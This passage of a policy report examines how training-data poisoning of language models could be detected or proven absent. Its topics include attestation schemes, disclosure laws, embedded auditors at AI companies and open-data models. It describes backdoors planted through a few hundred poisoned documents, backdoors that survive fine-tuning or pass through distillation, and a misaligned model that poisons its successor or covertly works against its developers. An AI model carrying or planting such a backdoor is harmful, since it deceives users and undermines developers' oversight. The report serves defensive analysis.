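One response is to attest where the machine is. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation housing a server sign a certificate for its processor's unique number. A verifier then checks both the chip's attestation and the organisation's certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. This stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. Sakurai assumes that the organisation is honest and guards its machines, so a developer's certificate for its own servers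 would give no added protection against that developer. A verifier who distrusts the developer would want training to take place on someone else's premises or under inspection.

### Signed files and ingredient lists

Software companies already use simpler records to protect programs on their way to customers, and some now apply them to models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, supports a standard for signing models in which the developer hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. A customer who downloads the files can then check that they match the list.

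The same foundation hosts SLSA, a set of security levels for records of how a file was built. At the first level, the producer supplies a record of the process and its inputs. At the second, the service that built the file signs the record, and at the third, the service must also prevent its users from forging the record. A bill of materials lists components, which for a model can include its datasets and base model.

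A signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it. A user could detect that an insider had replaced the weights afterwards or that a website had served an altered copy, but not anything that happened before signing. If Souly and colleagues had signed their German-switching model, the signature would still be valid. A bill of materials depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it, because nothing in the list ties the datasets to the weights.

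Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers filter data for poison and keep auditable records of which data they used and where it came from. If a supplier turns out to be compromised, a developer with such records can work out which of its models are affected.

### A combined scheme

Put together, these tools could let a developer show that a model came from filtered data without publishing any of it:

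1. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a hash tree over its raw corpus.
2. The developer and the verifier agree on a filter. An enclave checks the raw corpus against the root, runs the filter on every document, and signs a statement that contains the old root, the hash of the filter and a new root for the documents that remain.
3. A second enclave checks the filtered documents against the new root and trains the model. It signs the hashes of the data, the training program, the settings, the starting weights and the finished model.
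4. The developer repeats steps 1 to 3 for each later stage of training, starting each time from the model that the previous stage produced.
5. The developer signs the final model, and the enclave that serves it to customers attests that its weights have the same hash.

The verifier checks every signature and confirms that the output of each step is the input of the next. Chantasantitam and colleagues have built a system that covers the main steps. It attests both the processing of a dataset and the training that follows, and lets a verifier chain the two. The largest model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

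The verifier should also require the enclave to draw the random numbers itself or derive them from the committed corpus. Someone has to read the training program too, because the attestation contains only its hash. If the program's code contained a few poisoned examples, the enclave would train on them and sign the result.

| Claim | Does the scheme prove it? |
|---|---|
| The developer fixed the raw corpus before training | Yes, if the root has a reliable date |
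| The agreed filter ran on every document in that corpus | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| The model came from the filtered data and nothing else | Yes, if the hardware is sound, the training program is honest and every stage is covered |
| Customers are using that model | Yes, if the enclave that serves it is sound |
| The documents came from where the developer says | No |
| People's ratings in the later stages are genuine | No, only that the enclave received them |
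| The filtered data contains no poison | No |
| The model has no backdoor | No |

The scheme is strongest against an insider who adds examples after the filter has run, or who swaps the finished model. It also works against a dishonest developer if someone else controls the machines. It is much less useful to a company that fine-tunes another organisation's model, because nobody has attested the weights the company starts from.

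The scheme protects against an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages only as well as the filter removes them. Suppose 5,000 poisoned documents enter the raw corpus and the filter catches 95% of them. The remaining 250 are as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, and every signature in the chain would still be valid. The AI judge and the word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues tried on Phantom Transfer caught a far smaller share of the poisoned data.

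The commitment does allow the corpus to be checked again with a better filter. If researchers later learn to recognise a new kind of poison, an enclave can run the new filter on the same committed corpus and sign the result, still without revealing the documents. Customers would then know whether the model they use was trained on data that the new filter rejects. This works only if the developer has kept the corpus, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

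## What do laws, outside auditors and open-data models supply today?

Disclosure laws give the public a description of a model's training data, but not the data itself. Outside auditors now see parts of the training record at Anthropic and OpenAI, although the terms reported so far do not mention the pretraining corpus. Only a few open-data models come with nearly the whole training record, and they are well behind the leading commercial models.

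### What the law makes developers publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's template, the developer gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in broad ranges and names the large public datasets it used. It also states whether it used licensed data, its own users' data or the output of other models. For web pages, it names its crawlers, says when they collected the data, and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

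California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system offered to Californians. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points in general ranges, the collection dates, and whether the developer cleaned the data or added synthetic data.

A poisoned corpus and a clean one could have identical summaries under either law. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor came to about 420,000 tokens. The EU's middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer with a 260-billion-token corpus could add more than 20 million times that amount of poisoned text and still report the same band. The list of domains doesn't help much either. A small site may fall outside the top 10%, and the name of a large one, such as a code-sharing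 site, doesn't show which of its pages are poisoned.

The summaries are more useful for checking whether a known page could have entered the corpus. A page published after the developer stopped collecting data is not in the corpus, though its text could be if it had already appeared elsewhere. Crawler names help too, because website owners can look for them in their server logs. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says that site operators can easily tell when its crawler has visited. A log entry would show that the company downloaded the page, but not that the page survived filtering.

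Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

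The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they obtained and selected their training data. They don't have to publish this documentation, but they must give it to the AI Office on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they still have to publish a summary of their training data.

Voluntary disclosure adds little to this. The December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the criteria had also changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects the companies were least open about, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to rebuild its data and gave auditors access to it. Anthropic's entry is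 more typical, listing web crawling, the company's own products, licensing, human annotation and data generated in-house. An attacker might use any of those routes, so the list doesn't rule out poisoning.

### Auditors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this misses much of the risk, including the possibility that a misaligned model poisons its successor. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

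Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive and offers evaluators deep access as a substitute for publishing it. Anthropic also says that adequate access must extend to how its models were trained, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR's six staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, but the reported terms do not specify whether those teams, and therefore METR's staff, can read the corpus or the training logs.

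Two of the reported exclusions could matter for poisoning. METR cannot see customer data, which could hide part of the corpus, since Anthropic says that some of its training data comes from its own products. METR also cannot see the model architecture, which is needed to repeat a training step, so it could not replay a run unless Anthropic ran the computation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four assessors the company chose. The things OpenAI may share with them include checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, but only "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The details below come from OpenAI's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

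| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | "Relevant" training data and code, records of interventions in training, reinforcement learning results with their rewards, and answers from intermediate checkpoints |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from that run's checkpoints, the model's outputs during the run, and monitoring records |
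| Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Model internals |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The tests, their results and supporting data on model behaviour |

None of these descriptions mentions the pretraining corpus. Apollo's right to "relevant" training data might include some of it, but the two sides disagree about the extent of Apollo's access. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

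This kind of access spans more than one of the four levels. Apollo can see the rewards from a reinforcement learning run, which belong to the full training record, but it may only be able to query the checkpoints, not inspect their weights. The rewards could help it notice an insider who had altered scores, but would not help it detect a poisoned web page that entered during pretraining.

Apollo's assessors look for models that work against their developers' intentions, not for poisoned data in particular, and a loyalty that a developer had planted on purpose would serve those intentions. Even if OpenAI gave Apollo the entire corpus, the team would be too small to read much of it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, or two person-years. At a minute per document, they could read about 240,000 documents, which would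 give them about a 21% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents among 260 million in the earlier example. They would have to rely on software to choose what to read.

Assessors also depend on what employees tell them. Critics of the OpenAI programme told Boise State Public Radio that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An employee who noticed odd changes to a dataset might therefore find it hard to tell assessors in private. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

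The public learns less than the assessors do. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. That assessment covered the speed of Anthropic's research and was separate from the new embedded programme. Under the new programme's terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

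OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If either evaluator examined a corpus for poison, outsiders would probably get a verdict and a description of what had been left out, but not the evidence needed to check the verdict.

The companies also choose who audits them. Government evaluators would avoid that problem but have conflicts of their own, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank FAI, because the agencies able to test frontier models belong to the executive branch, which could itself want models that favour it. The commentary proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. It adds that this would benefit developers, because a developer under pressure to insert a backdoor could truthfully reply that the backdoor would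 be detected. No existing test of a finished model supports that reply, and a new evaluator would need the training data and records to come close to supporting it.

### Models that come with their data

A few organisations publish models together with the data that produced them.

| Models | What the developer published | What is still missing | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023), up to 12 billion parameters | The corpus, the order in which each model saw it, code, and 154 checkpoints per model | A guarantee of identical results on other hardware | Below any current commercial model, with no training as an assistant |
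| Apertus (Swiss public universities, September 2025), 8 and 70 billion | Code, checkpoints, and scripts for rebuilding a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from public datasets | A ready-made copy of the exact corpus | Its developers compare it with Meta's Llama 3 from 2024 |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, November 2025), 7 and 32 billion | Data for every stage, code and checkpoints | A guarantee of identical results on other hardware, and the history of the outside models that wrote some of the data | The largest comes close to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from April 2025 |

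Users of these models can do almost everything a careful developer could. They can search the corpus for suspicious text, trace an answer to documents that share its wording, or retrain from a checkpoint with some documents left out. Pythia's training is the easiest to retrace, because its developers trained all the models on the same data in the same order and published that order. None of the three training runs can be replayed bit for bit, as Open-1B's can.

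Access to training data can also be lost. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, included a collection of pirated books called Books3, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from publishers. Apertus's developers reduced this risk by excluding sites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even when the text had been collected before the request. But rebuilding their corpus produces the same data only if the underlying public datasets have not changed.

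A published corpus can still contain poisoned data. Most of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, comes from the kind of crawled pages on which Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments. Attackers can also test poisoned text against the published filters.

The record of OLMo 3's training data also has gaps. Its developer trained the reasoning version partly on worked solutions written by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1, whose training data is secret. Anyone can read those solutions, but reading may not be enough to detect poisoning, because some attacks hide a preference in text that looks innocent. The risk here is probably small, since the attack that crossed between model families worked on datasets in which most or all of the examples were poisoned.

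No open-data model matches the best commercial models of late 2026. At best, developers of open-data models compare them with models from 2024 and early 2025. A company that needs the most capable model can't get that model's training data, but one with a simple, sensitive task might reasonably accept a weaker model that it can investigate.

### Weights without a history

Many companies choose a third option, a model whose weights they can download but whose training data is secret. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese models of this kind because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call the trend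 a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

A company that fine-tunes such a model starts from weights that may already contain a backdoor, and its own data changes them only somewhat. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a harmful command planted in pretraining survived supervised fine-tuning almost undiminished. The company can document all the data it added and still know nothing about the original training data. European law does little to supply that information. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and even then the training-data summary covers only the data used for the modification.

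Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can combine two unknown training histories. In January 2025 DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1 that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. A defect in one of these smaller models could come from R1 or from the original Qwen or Llama model. A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase is less likely to pass from teacher to student than a general preference is, because the teacher produces the payload only if the distillation prompts happen to contain the phrase. General preferences pass more easily when both models started from the same weights.

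The worry about Chinese models in particular is probably overstated. A leading American model served over the internet has training data that is just as secret, and its customers don't get the weights. A company that downloads a model can scan it, run it on its own machines without an internet connection, and check that nobody has changed the files since. CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 for insecure code without going through DeepSeek's own service because the weights were public. A planted backdoor would also stay in the published file permanently, where better scanners might one day expose it, so a developer that planted one would be risking its reputation for years.

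The case for concern is that the developer controls the training. It can use as many poisoned documents as a backdoor requires, without having to get 250 of them past anyone's filter, and it can tune the model to pass every public scanner. A government could also pressure a developer. One popular base model may be used in hundreds of products, including agents that can run commands, and a single trigger could work in all of them. The harm could also be unintended. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write worse code for Tibet, but users would still get the vulnerabilities.

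The argument for caution is strongest for agents and for code that runs in sensitive systems, where one hidden behaviour could do great damage. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would change who the likely attackers are, which may be reason enough for a government to do it. But it wouldn't let the user check more of the training unless the new model came with its data.

### Official advice to developers

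In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It advises developers to use reliable sources, record where data came from in a signed log that allows additions but no changes, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. It also recommends encryption, strict access controls and repeated risk assessments.

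Most of this protects data after a developer has acquired it, so it does nothing about poison that was already there. The guide also says that model suppliers should be able to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this even if the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had noticed.

In their 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne recommend three protections against insiders besides the data filters and records mentioned earlier: tamper-proof logs of activity on the training systems, a programme for detecting insider threats, and monitoring that can block harmful behaviour by models in use, even if nobody has found its cause. Of all these measures, only the monitoring still helps when the training record is missing or false.

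Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Published experiments have so far pretrained poisoned models of at most 13 billion parameters, and these exercises could show whether the same attacks work on commercial models and get past commercial filters. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these defences underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get them funded. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary, and most of the records they call for would stay with the developer.

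The table shows what each source currently provides at the four levels of access. For the embedded auditors, it shows what they can see, which is more than they can publish.

| Source | Outputs | Weights | Corpus | Rest of the training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary and AB 2013 | No | No | A description of sources and approximate size | Collection dates and some processing steps |
| Transparency Index | No | No | Whatever each company chose to disclose | Whatever each company chose to disclose |
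| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Not stated, and architecture is excluded | Not stated, and customer data is excluded | Not stated |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes | Model internals for Goodfire | "Relevant" training data for Apollo, with no mention of the pretraining corpus | Parts of the reinforcement learning record for Apollo and METR |
| Open-weight models without data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open-data models | Yes | Yes | Yes, though users have to rebuild Apertus's | Mostly, and most completely for Pythia |
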